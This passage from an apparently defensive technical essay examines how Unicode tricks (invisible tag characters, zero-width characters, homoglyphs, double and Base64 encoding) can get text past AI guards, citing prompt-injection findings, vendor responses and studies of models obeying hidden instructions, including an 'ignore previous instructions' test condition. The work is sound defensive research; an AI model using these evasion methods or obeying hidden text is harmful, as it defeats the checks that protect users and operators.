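Zero-width joiners and non-joiners are necessary in Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts, as Saint-Andre and Blanchet note, and removing one can change a word, as when the Persian for "a letter" becomes "names of". In languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words, the zero-width space shows software where a word or line may break. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes the processing of a large collection of scanned books, removes zero-width spaces anyway because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. That is reasonable for scanned books but harder to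 justify for a chatbot with Thai users.

Tag characters have one common legitimate use, in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. Each is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell out the region. If a sanitizer strips the tags, the model receives a plain black flag. AWS considers this a minor limitation, which seems right for most businesses.

Replacing look-alikes can be much more destructive. The translit documentation shows that its own cleaning sequence for guards turns Москва, the Russian name for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", a mixture of scripts that isn't a word in any language. A guard that understands Russian may fail to recognise words altered this way, so a step meant to help the guard could hide harmful text from it. Some programs go further and delete every character outside ASCII, which reduces "Привет мир" ("hello world") to a single space.

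A large table of look-alikes damages English text too. Shill and Nandi compared their table of 47 pairs with the Unicode Consortium's full table, which has 1,861 entries that map to ASCII characters. The full table caught 98% of the substituted characters and the small one caught 62%, but in one collection the full table also rewrote 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small one. Four of the nine detectors mislabeled more human writing as AI-generated with the full table, while none did with the small one. The extra coverage did not improve detection either.

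Cleaning can also spoil valid instructions. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on a robot model. On valid commands, the model kept 99.7% of its normal success rate with NFKC, 96.9% with spelling correction, and 94.2% when each command was replaced with the nearest approved task. The last two methods gave far better protection than NFKC. Replacement can work for a robot with a short list of tasks, but a general chatbot has no list of approved requests to choose from.

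### Rules that depend on context

RFC 8264 permits a joiner only where a rule confirms that the surrounding characters call for one, rather than keeping or deleting every invisible character. If no rule exists, or the rule gives no clear answer, the whole string is invalid. The Persian word keeps its non-joiner, but a non-joiner in the middle of an English word makes the string invalid.

The standard is also stricter about identifiers, where safety comes first, than about free-form strings, where people need more freedom of expression.

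| Characters | Identifiers, such as user names | Free-form strings, such as passwords and nicknames |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiners and non-joiners | only in a suitable context | only in a suitable context |
| Compatibility characters, such as the ligature ﬁ | forbidden | allowed |
| Spaces | forbidden | allowed |
| Symbols and punctuation outside ASCII | forbidden | allowed |
| Tag characters and variation selectors | forbidden | forbidden |

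A message to a chatbot is closest to a free-form string, but even the rules for free-form strings would reject the Scottish flag emoji. A designer who wants to keep such flags needs a further contextual rule that allows tag characters only as part of a valid flag.

Context does not solve the problem of look-alike characters. RFC 8264 leaves them unchanged because their resemblance depends on the font, and because software cannot tell with certainty which of two similar names is the fake. It recommends that services restrict each name to one script. That works for names but not for messages, since an English message may legitimately quote a Russian sentence.

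They also concede that accepting only ASCII is often the safest option, and call this unfortunate. Spotify had considered the same restriction after its account takeovers and found it unattractive in a global market. For a chatbot, an ASCII-only rule would exclude most of the world's languages.

### One copy for matching, another for delivery

Much of the damage is avoidable if the heavily cleaned text never reaches the target model. A program can make two copies of a message. It cleans one thoroughly and uses it only to check for forbidden words or patterns. It applies light normalization, such as NFC, to the other and sends that copy to the model with its Russian words, fractions and superscripts intact.

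Several projects already use normalized text only for comparison. Spotify's verbatim and canonical user names are a simple case. *Institutional Books* uses NFKC and other lossy conversions only to find passages with the same underlying text, and never stores the result or shows it to readers. According to translit's documentation, developers should compare the cleaned text with their policy and not rewrite the prompt. The Unicode Consortium intended its look-alike skeletons for the same purpose. According to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the standard describes them as unsuitable for display and for normalizing identifiers.

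A copy normalized for matching can still be garbled, as Москва was, so a guard that relies on it alone would miss some harmful text in other scripts. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the canonical text, raising an alert when normalization removes invisible characters, and recording what it dropped. This takes extra processing, and the alerts need contextual rules, or ordinary Persian messages would trigger them.

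The greater danger of keeping separate copies for matching and delivery is that the guard and the model receive different texts by design, which is the fault that canonicalizing first was supposed to fix. OpenClaw's boundary markers and MongoDB's server names both failed in this way. In a chatbot, an instruction hidden in tag characters could be removed from the matching copy but remain in the delivery copy. The guard would then approve the message without checking the instruction, which would still reach the model.

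Designers can reduce this risk by deleting from the delivery copy everything that the matching copy drops, unless a contextual rule shows that it belongs there. Blocking is also safer than repair because the program doesn't have to transfer changes from one copy to the other, the step at which OpenClaw's sanitizer lost track of its position in the text. Look-alike letters are still difficult, because the delivery copy has to keep Cyrillic letters for people who write in Russian, and the guard's decision therefore depends on an assumption about how the model will interpret them.

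## How can deleting text create what a filter was meant to remove?

Deleting unwanted characters from the text that goes to the model can create something harmful, even though it adds nothing, because it joins pieces of text that were harmless apart. MITRE's *CWE-182*, which dates from 2006, calls this weakness "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value". It covers any program whose filtering shrinks data into a value that breaks a security rule.

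### How a filter can put back what it deletes

A filter that deletes the word "ham" in one pass from left to right can still output "ham". Given "hhamam", it deletes the only "ham", in the middle, and the remaining "h" and "am" join to form "ham".

A filter that removes sequences of two or more characters can create a new match, because each deletion joins the text on either side of it. A filter that judges each character separately can't fail this way, because it has already decided to keep every character in its output.

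MITRE lists several old cases, most of them about file paths. One program used a search pattern to stop visitors from getting out of a folder with "../", the sequence central to the IIS flaw. The pattern reduced ".../...//" to "../". Deleting every "../" in a single pass does this, because the pass removes two of them and the leftover two dots and slash form a third. Another program tried to block cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people view. It deleted a script tag nested inside another, and the halves of the outer tag could then join.

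MITRE advises programmers to specify what input is acceptable, then reject everything else or transform it until it fits, rather than relying only on searching for bad input.

### A gateway that looks for "delete"

The deletion may also happen in a different program from the check. Davis and Suignard (2014), in *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36*, describe a gateway that checks incoming text for the word "delete". Someone sends the word with a noncharacter in the middle, one of 66 code points that Unicode permanently reserves for programs' internal use. The gateway lets the text through because it doesn't contain "delete" and may be harmless as it stands. A process behind the gateway then silently removes the noncharacter, leaving the word "delete" in the text.

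This is the order of events in CWE-181, but the process that drops the character may be routine cleanup rather than a security measure. Some versions of the Unicode standard before 5.2 allowed even software that was supposed to preserve the meaning of text to delete noncharacters. Noncharacters can also reach the gateway, because the Unicode Consortium does not forbid them in text that programs exchange.

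Converting text between encodings can also join pieces that were separate. Some East Asian encodings use sequences to switch between character sets, and a pair of switches with nothing between them can appear in the middle of a word. Davis and Suignard warn that a converter must not simply skip such a pair. They also describe a faulty UTF-8 decoder that drops the valid character after a broken sequence. If that character is the ">" that closes an HTML tag, the ordinary text that follows becomes part of the tag.

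One remedy is to delete first and check afterwards. MITRE links CWE-182 to a 2011 coding rule for Java titled "Eliminate noncharacter code points before validation". In that order, the gateway would find "delete" and block it. The rule is sound for noncharacters, but the gateway is safe only if no later process deletes anything else.

### The tag character that survived its own filter

AWS found a less obvious case in a Java function that people often recommend online for removing tag characters, the invisible code points that can carry instructions to a language model. The function reads a text one code point at a time and copies everything except the tag characters. Because of how Java represents characters, one pass of this function isn't safe, even though by the reasoning above it should be for a filter that checks single characters.

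Java handles text as UTF-16, which uses 16-bit units. Code points above U+FFFF do not fit in one unit, so UTF-16 writes each as a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. A surrogate on its own does not represent a character. Tag characters are above U+FFFF, so deleting the text between two matching surrogates can create a tag character.

AWS tested the function on a tag character with an unpaired high surrogate before it and an unpaired low surrogate after it. The function removed the tag character but kept the two surrogates, since neither is a tag character by itself. This left them side by side in the output, where Java read them as a pair, forming a new tag character.

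Java follows the standard here. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance* gives an example of two strings that are each invalid UTF-16 because they contain only half of a surrogate pair. Joining them produces valid text in which the two halves form a character that neither string contained. The standard describes this operation as perfectly reasonable. It becomes a problem only when a filter checks the strings separately and doesn't check the joined text.

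In Python, by contrast, a single pass removes every tag character. A Python string is a sequence of whole code points, so two stray surrogates can stand next to each other without merging. AWS attributes this behavior to UTF-8, but the string representation matters more. Python also reports an error for unpaired surrogates unless the programmer explicitly allows them.

The repaired Java function makes two main changes. It deletes unpaired surrogates as well as tag characters, and it repeats the whole pass until the text stops changing. Either change alone would have kept tag characters out of the Java string, although AWS presents the repetition as essential. The first pass deletes every unpaired surrogate, which leaves no halves that could join, so the second pass never has anything to delete.

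Deleting the stray surrogates also helps because, according to AWS, many models can combine two adjacent surrogates into one character, even where Python keeps them separate. A Python filter that removed only complete tag characters could therefore output a string that looks clean but still lets the model recover a hidden tag character.

The published Java code also deletes some valid text. It checks only the lowest 16 bits of each code point when testing for surrogates, so it matches some ordinary characters above U+FFFF, including the symbols of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages.

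### Why the loop ends

Repeating a filter until the text stops changing is a useful fix for "ham" and for nested tags, where deleting stray halves is not an option. The loop always ends if the filter only deletes text.

Each pass either shortens the text by at least one character or leaves it unchanged, which stops the loop. A text of *n* characters therefore needs at most *n* passes that change it and one final pass that doesn't. For "ham", every pass that changes the text removes at least three characters, so there can be at most *n*/3 of them.

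The final pass left the text unchanged, so the output is a fixed point of the filter and contains nothing that the filter would delete. The loop is therefore idempotent, unlike a single pass of the "ham" filter.

This guarantee can be slow to reach. Someone could nest "ham" inside itself 10,000 times in only 30,000 characters. Each pass would remove one "ham" and expose the next, so the loop would need 10,000 passes to empty the text and would read about 150 million characters in total. A designer can limit the number of passes and reject any text that is still changing at the limit, as RFC 8264 does for user names.

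The proof depends on the text getting shorter, so it doesn't apply to filters that replace or escape text. HTML represents an ampersand as `&amp;`, which itself begins with an ampersand. A loop that kept escaping ampersands until nothing changed would produce `&amp;amp;` on its second pass and never finish.

### What a fixed point does not guarantee

A fixed point is a property of one filter and one text. Suppose the "ham" loop receives "h-am". It finds nothing to delete and passes the text on. If a later step removes hyphens, the next program receives "ham". The loop worked as proved, but it never ran on the later step's output.

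Deleting characters after a filter has run is a normal part of text processing. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* describe a standard operation for comparing identifiers, toNFKC_CaseFold, that removes differences in capitalization, replaces compatibility characters with their standard equivalents, and deletes invisible characters. If a filter for forbidden names runs before this operation, it can miss a name that is split by an invisible character, and the operation then restores the name by deleting that character. The filter has to run after the operation, or once more at the end.

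Repeating the entire chain until nothing changes would also expose the forbidden name to the filter. But normalization can lengthen the text, so the argument from length no longer proves that this larger loop ends. The designer would need another proof or a limit on the number of passes.

A filter's fixed point can be dangerous to the program that receives it, even if nothing changes the text afterward. In another of MITRE's cases, a web server removed "./" from ".../...//" and ended up with "...". One pass would leave "..../" and a second would leave "...", so the server seems to have repeated the removal. The result was a fixed point because it contained no "./". But some older versions of Windows took "..." to mean "go up two folders", and the filter had no rule for removing it.

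### Delete, replace or reject

A sanitizer can avoid most of this by replacing text instead of deleting it, usually with U+FFFD (�), the replacement character, which Unicode provides to stand for anything a program could not convert. The table shows the three possible responses applied to the gateway example, assuming the process behind the gateway handles the stray noncharacter.

| Response | What the next program receives | Main drawback |
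|---|---|---|
| Delete it | "delete" | the two halves join |
| Replace it with U+FFFD | "de�lete" | visible clutter in the text |
| Reject the text | nothing | innocent users may get a refusal |

A filter that replaces each match with U+FFFD, instead of deleting it, needs only one pass, as long as it doesn't match U+FFFD itself. A new match could form only where text was removed, and each of those places now contains a U+FFFD. In the Java case, replacing the tag character would have kept the two stray surrogates apart.

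Davis and Suignard prefer replacement to deletion for two reasons. Deletion "joins characters that would have been separate", and U+FFFD, the replacement character, has no meaning in programming languages or structured data, so a program that finds it in place of a command will usually just report an error. Other substitutes are riskier; a full stop, for example, can change the meaning of a file path. If the output can't represent U+FFFD, they suggest a question mark, which attackers seem less able to exploit than most other characters.

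The security report their draft belongs to has not been maintained since 2014, and the Unicode Consortium warns that newer standards have replaced parts of it and that some of its recommendations may be misleading. However, the draft's advice on deletion agrees with more recent text. Version 17.0 of the Unicode Standard, published in 2025, requires software to treat an invalid sequence as an error, either by signalling it or by inserting a marker such as U+FFFD. It strongly discourages silently ignoring the sequence, because the text before and after it can join and take on a new meaning.

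Earlier versions of the Unicode Standard allowed software to delete noncharacters, but deleting one now counts as changing the meaning of the text. The Unicode Consortium recommends replacing an unexpected noncharacter with U+FFFD rather than simply deleting it. To explain why, the 2025 standard still refers readers to the report that is no longer maintained.

These rules cover invalid sequences and noncharacters, whereas tag characters and joiners are valid. The standard has no general ban on deleting tag characters and joiners, and its own comparison operation deletes them. But any deletion joins the text on either side, which can create what the filter was meant to remove. Freytag and colleagues also counted a tag character outside a valid flag emoji as misplaced in their proposal for version 18.0, so software should make it visible.

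Rejecting the input gives the strongest guarantee because it creates no new text. Davis and Suignard say that the simplest safe way to handle an invalid sequence is to stop with an error, but that many programs need to salvage as much text as possible. A web browser, for example, usually replaces a few broken sequences and displays the rest of the page.

Innocent users can also send broken text. The Unicode Consortium points out that cutting a UTF-16 string at an arbitrary position can split a surrogate pair. If an app shortens a user's long message in the middle of an emoji, the message can end with a stray surrogate, and a strict filter would refuse it.

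AWS offers rejection as an alternative to its Java and Python functions. Developers can describe tag characters to its guard layer as a forbidden topic, with sample phrases, and the guard blocks messages that contain these characters. AWS advises testing this on expected traffic for false alarms. Developers should also check the samples. One of the two suggested descriptions covers tag characters written as surrogate pairs, but its five samples decode to variation selectors between U+E0120 and U+E017F, outside the range of tag characters, which ends at U+E007F.

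For a chatbot, replacement is probably the better response to a stray surrogate, which has no meaning and often comes from splitting a string in the middle of a character. Rejection is easier to justify for tag characters outside a flag emoji, since hardly anyone types those by accident. Replacement protects a language model less than it protects a conventional program, because a model may well read "de�lete" as "delete".

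## Why can a guard read different text from the model it protects?

Even when a guard is the last step in a chain, the target model can receive something different from what the guard approved. Language models process text as tokens, which are numbered pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of one. A program called a tokenizer converts the text into tokens, and many tokenizers also normalize the text or delete characters before splitting it. A guard that is itself a language model or a smaller neural network has its own tokenizer, which may follow different rules from the target model's.

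### One word and its readers

In early 2026, somebody sent millions of phishing e-mails with an invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding". The senders wanted to hide these words from spam filters, and recipients saw ordinary offers of business loans. Microsoft (2026), whose e-mail filter detected the e-mails, found no hidden instructions for a language model in those it examined.

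| Reader | What it works from | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient | shapes on the screen | "funding" |
| A keyword filter | code points | eight code points, with an extra one among the seven letters |
| A classifier whose tokenizer keeps the character | tokens | perhaps "fun", a rare token and "ding" |
| A classifier whose tokenizer deletes the character | tokens | "funding" |

Microsoft's search rule for tag characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. On the busiest weekdays it matched over two million, and daily matches dropped sharply only after 15 May.

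The text a filter should read depends on whether it protects a person or a model. A spam filter protects a person, so it should try to recover what the person sees. Microsoft's filter can do this by taking a picture of the message and extracting the words with optical character recognition (OCR). This method would be a mistake for a chatbot's guard if the model it protects then received the original text, because hidden instructions don't show up in a picture.

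### How tokenizers change text

A tokenizer normalizes text, cuts it into rough pieces such as words, and then splits those pieces into tokens, according to *Normalization and pre-tokenization* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes software for running them. Normalization alone can give two models different inputs from the same text.

Hugging Face's *Normalizers* lists the options in its software. One reproduces the cleaning done for BERT, a Google language model on which many text classifiers are based. By default it lower-cases the text, strips accents and removes control characters. SentencePiece, another common tokenizer program, applies a variant of NFKC unless the model's developers choose otherwise, according to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*. They can add case folding, which is mostly lower-casing, or switch normalization off. The string "CAFÉ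 2⁵" shows the difference:

| Normalization in the tokenizer | Text that remains |
|---|---|
| BERT's default | cafe 2⁵ |
| SentencePiece's default | CAFÉ 25 |
| SentencePiece's default with case folding | café 25 |
| None | CAFÉ 2⁵ |

If a message contains 2⁵, a guard with SentencePiece's default normalization would check it as 25, while a target model without normalization would treat it as 32. That is harmless, but the same mismatch can affect a word that the guard is meant to detect. If the target's tokenizer normalizes and the guard's does not, the chain has the fault that MITRE lists as CWE-180, validating before canonicalizing. The conversion happens inside the model, where a programmer reviewing the chain is unlikely to look.

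Tokenizers have ordering problems too. The step that strips accents deletes combining marks, so it should normally run after NFD or NFKD, which separate the accent from the letter. On its own, it would leave a single-character é unchanged. According to its documentation, SentencePiece also does not implement NFKC in full, so a guard that applies standard NFKC may not produce exactly the text a SentencePiece model receives.

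The methods for splitting text into tokens differ too, and Hugging Face's *Components* describes the main ones. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and merges the pairs that occur together most often. WordPiece, which BERT uses, looks for the longest pieces in its vocabulary first. Unigram compares several ways of splitting a text and picks the most probable. The choice of method hardly matters for ordinary text, because each model has learned from its own kind of token, but it does matter for characters that the vocabulary lacks.

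During normalization, a tokenizer may delete a character that isn't in its vocabulary. If it doesn't, it may replace the character with an "unknown" token. Every missing piece gets the same token, so the model's input shows that something was there but not what it was. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this by building their vocabulary from the 256 possible byte values, which can represent any text. Some SentencePiece models also fall back to bytes. *SentencePieceOptions.cs*, a file in Microsoft's .NET source code, describes this as encoding unknown tokens as sequences of bytes.

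Invisible characters can reach a model intact. *Out of Sight* (2026), which proposes using them to protect web pages from AI crawlers, points out that tokenizers can map them to token IDs, which changes the model's input.

The worst case for a chatbot is a guard whose tokenizer discards characters that the target model's tokenizer keeps, because the guard then approves a message without checking all the text the model receives. In the reverse case, the guard's tokenizer keeps a character that the target's discards, and the guard may fail to recognise a word that the target can read.

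Even if a guard and its target model have matching tokenizers, the match may not last. Willison (2026), who maintains a token-counting tool, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a different tokenizer from Opus 4.6, apparently the first time a new Claude model had changed it. Upgrading the target model but not the guard can therefore create a mismatch, even if nobody edits the chain.

### Hidden text in tag characters

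The best-documented mismatch is between what people see and what models read. Unicode's tag characters include an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character, so they can spell out whole English sentences. They were originally used to mark the language of a text, a use the Unicode Consortium deprecated years before ChatGPT appeared.

Software is supposed to display nothing for these characters, but not all software did. In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gave readers a file with the blog's name written in tag characters between two square brackets. Some browsers showed only the brackets. Others misidentified the file's encoding and showed accented letters and symbols, accidentally revealing the hidden text. The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in the comments that browsers would be safer if they showed tag characters as gibberish. Freytag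 and colleagues later proposed a similar approach for tag characters outside a valid flag emoji.

On 11 January 2024, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, posted on Twitter his discovery that language models could read invisible text. He pasted innocent-looking text containing invisible instructions into ChatGPT, which followed them and produced an image. According to Cisco, another user soon found that Grok, Twitter's own chatbot, was also affected.

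Nobody designed models to read hidden tag characters, and the explanations for why they can are still partly guesswork. Rich Harang, cited by Cisco, argued that the tokenizer splits each tag character into a tag part and an ordinary character, and that the model ignores the repetitive tag part. UTF-8 makes this plausible. In Language Log's file, each hidden letter takes four bytes, and only the last byte varies. A tokenizer that keeps bytes would preserve this pattern, and a model could learn it. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, thought that tag characters in the training data were responsible. The two accounts are compatible, since a model needs both a tokenizer that preserves the pattern and training from which to learn it.

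### How vendors responded

OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' programs use to reach its models, kept processing hidden characters for longer than ChatGPT's web application did, according to Candid.Technology's summary of an October 2024 Ars Technica article. Microsoft's Copilot began stripping these characters from user input in late September 2024.

According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, OpenAI seemed to be the only major model maker in 2025 that removed tag characters in the model or API, so developers who used other companies' models had to remove them themselves. Sourcegraph, which makes the coding agent Amp, quickly fixed the problem after receiving a report in June 2025, apparently by sanitizing the input.

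In October 2025, Android Authority reported tests by the security researcher Viktor Markopoulos in which Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible to hidden text, while ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot had protections. Google had no plans to change Gemini and regarded the matter as social engineering, meaning a trick played on the user, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. That description fits a user who is persuaded to paste a stranger's text into a chatbot, but it fits an assistant that opens e-mails by itself much less well, because better judgment by the user would not have prevented the attack.

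The finding that Claude was protected did not hold everywhere. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, describes a Claude 4.5 model that still followed hidden text inside GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. On 10 February, Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. It was unclear whether this change in Claude Code was deliberate, and the chat site claude.ai had no such protection for the same kind of file when Embrace The Red checked it around then. The protection probably belonged to particular products rather than to the model. If so, a developer can learn little from a model's name about whether hidden text will get through.

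### Do models act on text that people cannot see?

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, March 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It reverses the roles in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and programs can't. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. A model counted as complying if its reply contained only the hidden answer.

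Half of the hidden instructions used tag characters and the other half used two kinds of zero-width character. Each version came at four levels of help:

- no hint that anything was hidden
- a note in the system prompt that certain code points carried an instruction
- the full rules for decoding it
- the full rules, with the hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions

A control version of each question, with no hidden text, brought the total to 270 cases. Graves gave these repeatedly to five models, both with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 replies. The rates below are averages over both encodings and all four levels.

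| Model | Complied without the tool | Complied with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Graves also gives overall rates, from 47.4% for Sonnet 4 down to 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and labels them as results with tools. But each model's overall rate is near the midpoint of its rates in the two columns, so the overall rates almost certainly combine both conditions.

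Access to Python made such a difference because a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them. A guard is usually a plain classifier, so an agent that can run code may read text that the guard cannot.

The averages overstate the danger to an unsuspecting user. Without hints, models complied at most 1.1% of the time when they lacked the tool and 0 to 11% of the time when they had it. Rates reached 98% to 100% only when models had both the tool and decoding instructions. Someone who plants hidden text in a web page normally can't add hints to the system prompt. Graves therefore treats the hinted trials as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted ones as a measure of what they do spontaneously. Still, 11% would be a serious rate for an agent that reads thousands of untrusted pages.

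Models from the two companies differed in what they could read. With hints and the tool, Opus 4 followed instructions hidden in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 followed them about 70% of the time with zero-width characters but almost never with tags. Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data. A simpler explanation for the tag result is that OpenAI was already removing tags before the text reached the model, as Embrace The Red had reported. GPT-5.2 would then have had nothing to decode, even with Python, and the tag test would have measured OpenAI's sanitizer rather than the model.

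With the command to ignore previous instructions, compliance was lower than with the harmless wording for Opus 4 (23.9% against 32.0%) and higher for Sonnet 4 (59.6% against 43.7%). These figures are hard to compare because every trial with the command also supplied the full decoding rules, while the figures for the harmless wording seem to include trials with fewer hints or none. Sonnet 4's increase may therefore come from the extra hints.

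Newer models have since replaced all five, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over. The two conditions that mattered most, access to code and knowledge of the encoding, depend less on the particular model.

### How well guards cope with altered characters

A guard that catches hidden sentences can still be evaded by altering the characters in visible ones. Researchers at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University reported in 2025 that altered prompt injections (text that tries to make a model follow an outsider's instructions) evaded the detectors they tested at average rates from about 20% to 88%, depending on the detector. Because the rates varied so much, a good result for one guard is not a reason to trust another.

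More reassuringly, Microsoft says that layers such as sender and link reputation, which did not depend on catching the tag characters, flagged over 99% of the phishing campaign's messages. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service used to send most of them, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same verdict with or without invisible characters and treats heavy use of them as suspicious in itself.

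Both companies were describing their own products, and e-mail is also easier to filter. A filter can check an e-mail's sender, network address and links without reading the message. A chatbot's guard often has only the text, so it has little else to go on if an alteration stops it from reading that text correctly.

### Giving the guard and the model the same text

The most direct remedy is to clean the text once, send the identical result to the guard and the target model, and discard the original. A tag character removed before either one reads the text cannot make them read different text. Microsoft recommends cleaning text before filters check it ("normalize before you match") and applying the same normalization before text reaches an AI assistant.

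The guard's tokenizer and the target model's tokenizer may still treat the same text differently. If the target uses SentencePiece, a developer can reduce this difference, because the SentencePiece model file contains the normalization rule and a command-line tool can apply it to any text. The guard can then check the text as the target's tokenizer will normalize it. Developers who use a model only through an API often don't have this file.

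Shared text also has to be usable by the target model. NFKC would turn 2⁵ into 25 for both the guard and the target, so shared text can only undergo fairly gentle cleaning. OCR has a stronger form of this drawback, because if the target received only the words extracted from a picture, both systems would lose everything OCR misread along with the hidden text.

Graves considers filtering in the tokenizer the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden text. For most commercial models, only the vendor can add such a filter. The filter also needs precise rules, since deleting every zero-width character would damage Indic scripts and many emoji.

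Rejecting characters that an application never needs takes less work and does not depend on anyone's tokenizer. Microsoft's experience suggests that this works well for tag characters. The first version of its rule matched every tag character and kept catching the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches before the campaign came from e-mail-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is strong evidence of abuse. An application with a narrow purpose can be stricter still, for instance by accepting only ASCII letters and digits in a field for order numbers.

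A general chatbot can't refuse Cyrillic letters or Persian joiners, so the remaining option for those characters is to train the guard on varied text until it recognises words in their altered forms. This is the only one of these remedies that leaves the user's message unchanged, but it is also the least certain, because the guard may miss alterations that weren't in its training data. Training also can't teach the guard to identify a character that its tokenizer deletes or replaces with the unknown token. Developers should therefore check what the guard's tokenizer discards before they train it.

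## How much should a filter decode when the model can decode for itself?

An encoding disguises a whole message, whereas an altered character disguises one word at a time. A filter that can't reverse the encoding can't check the message. Web programmers have a firm rule to decode input exactly once, before any check. MITRE's *CWE-174* covers programs that break the rule by decoding the same input twice. The second decoding can undo any protection that ran after the first.

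Web addresses represent special characters by a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A slash becomes %2F and the percent sign itself becomes %25, so somebody can encode a slash and then encode the result:

| Stage | Text | Does it contain a slash? |
|---|---|---|
| As received | %252F | no |
| After one decoding | %2F | no |
| After two decodings | / | yes |

If a slash is doubly encoded, a filter that looks for slashes after the first decoding misses it, and the second decoding then produces it. MITRE's examples include a cross-site scripting defence that tried to remove slashes but missed such slashes.

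Decoding everything twice before the check would catch the slash, but it would corrupt legitimate text. If someone types the characters "%20" into a web form, the browser sends "%2520", and decoding once restores the original text. Decoding again would turn it into a space. The filter has to decode text as many times as it was encoded, which for a web form is once.

Microsoft's web server, IIS, broke this rule in 2001, seven months after the bulletin about overlong slashes. This time IIS decoded the address before checking it, but then mistakenly decoded it again, which once more let a visitor run programs on the server.

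The Apache HTTP Server had a related flaw in 2021. Version 2.4.49 changed the code that normalizes paths, and the new code failed to detect some encoded dots, so a request could reach files outside the permitted folders. Attackers were already exploiting this when the developers released version 2.4.50 on 4 October. That fix missed dots encoded twice, because a later step decoded the path again. Version 2.4.51 followed three days later.

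The fault still occurs. An October 2026 GCVE record describes it in Hono, a web framework. The router, which determines what checks a request must pass, matched the encoded path, while the function that serves files decoded it twice, so a visitor could fetch files without triggering the login check. Version 4.13.11 fixed this.

### The model as the last decoder

A programmer can list every decoder in a web server and put the check after the last one, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Models learn from their training data to read Base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few signs ("hello" becomes "aGVsbG8="), as well as simple ciphers, Morse code and dozens of human languages. A user can also ask a model to decode something, or can explain a new code in the message itself.

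According to AWS's *Common prompt injection attacks*, an attacker can write malicious instructions in a format such as Base64 to avoid an application's input filters, and can ask for the answer in an unusual format to avoid its output filters.

Even when the guard and the target model receive the same Base64 string, the target may be the only one that can decode it. Giving both models identical text, the remedy for tokenizer differences, therefore doesn't solve this problem. When only the target can decode the string, the last decoding happens inside it, after every input check, and produces no intermediate text that another filter could inspect. Following MITRE's rule to decode first and check afterwards would then require checking either the target's answer or its internal state.

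### What small models do with encoded requests

Models differ in how often they act as decoders. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, measured this on five small models that anyone can download: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The number before the B is each model's size in billions of parameters. No separate guard protected them, so the test measured the models' own behaviour.

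Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests and used fixed rules to produce six altered versions of each. Including the originals, that made 2,100 prompts, and five models answered each one, giving 10,500 replies. Another language model sorted most of the replies into four groups: harmful help, safe responses, misunderstandings of the request, and replies too garbled to judge. The table leaves out the last group, which made up less than 1.5% of the replies to any version.

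| Version of the request | Harmful help | Safe reply | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| With emojis | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| With invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| With homoglyphs | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Mixture of several changes | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

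These models gave the fewest harmful replies in Base64 largely because they misunderstood the requests, so counting only harmful replies would overstate their safety. When Maddula paired the results, 299 of the 343 requests that had received harmful help in plain text were misunderstood in Base64, and only 34 received a safe reply. Some models said they had decoded the message, then answered a different question. Mistral 7B responded to one request with a recipe for tomato sauce and to another with the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

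This protection disappears when the model gets better at decoding. Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 16% of the Base64 requests and Llama 3.1 8B misunderstood 27%, while the other three models each misunderstood more than 90%. Gemma 2 9B replied safely to 83% of them, so it could usually decode a request and still refuse it. Maddula also ran a larger model, GPT-OSS 20B, but reported it separately because its settings changed during the run. It misunderstood 4% of the requests with digits in place of letters, compared with an average of 36.5% for the five smaller models. Upgrading only the target model can therefore widen the gap between what it and the filter can decode, as well as the gap between their tokenizers.

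The averages in the first column mostly reflect one permissive model, Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of all the harmful replies and helped with 91% of the plain requests. The study placed invisible characters around each request, not inside its words, so it tested that disguise only weakly. Misunderstandings may also be overcounted, since a human checker confirmed 19 of 29 such labels in the three most heavily altered versions. The study had no harmless requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the models read encoded text badly in general or only when it was harmful. All five models ran in a compressed form, which may have made them worse at reading the requests.

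### What a fast scanner can read

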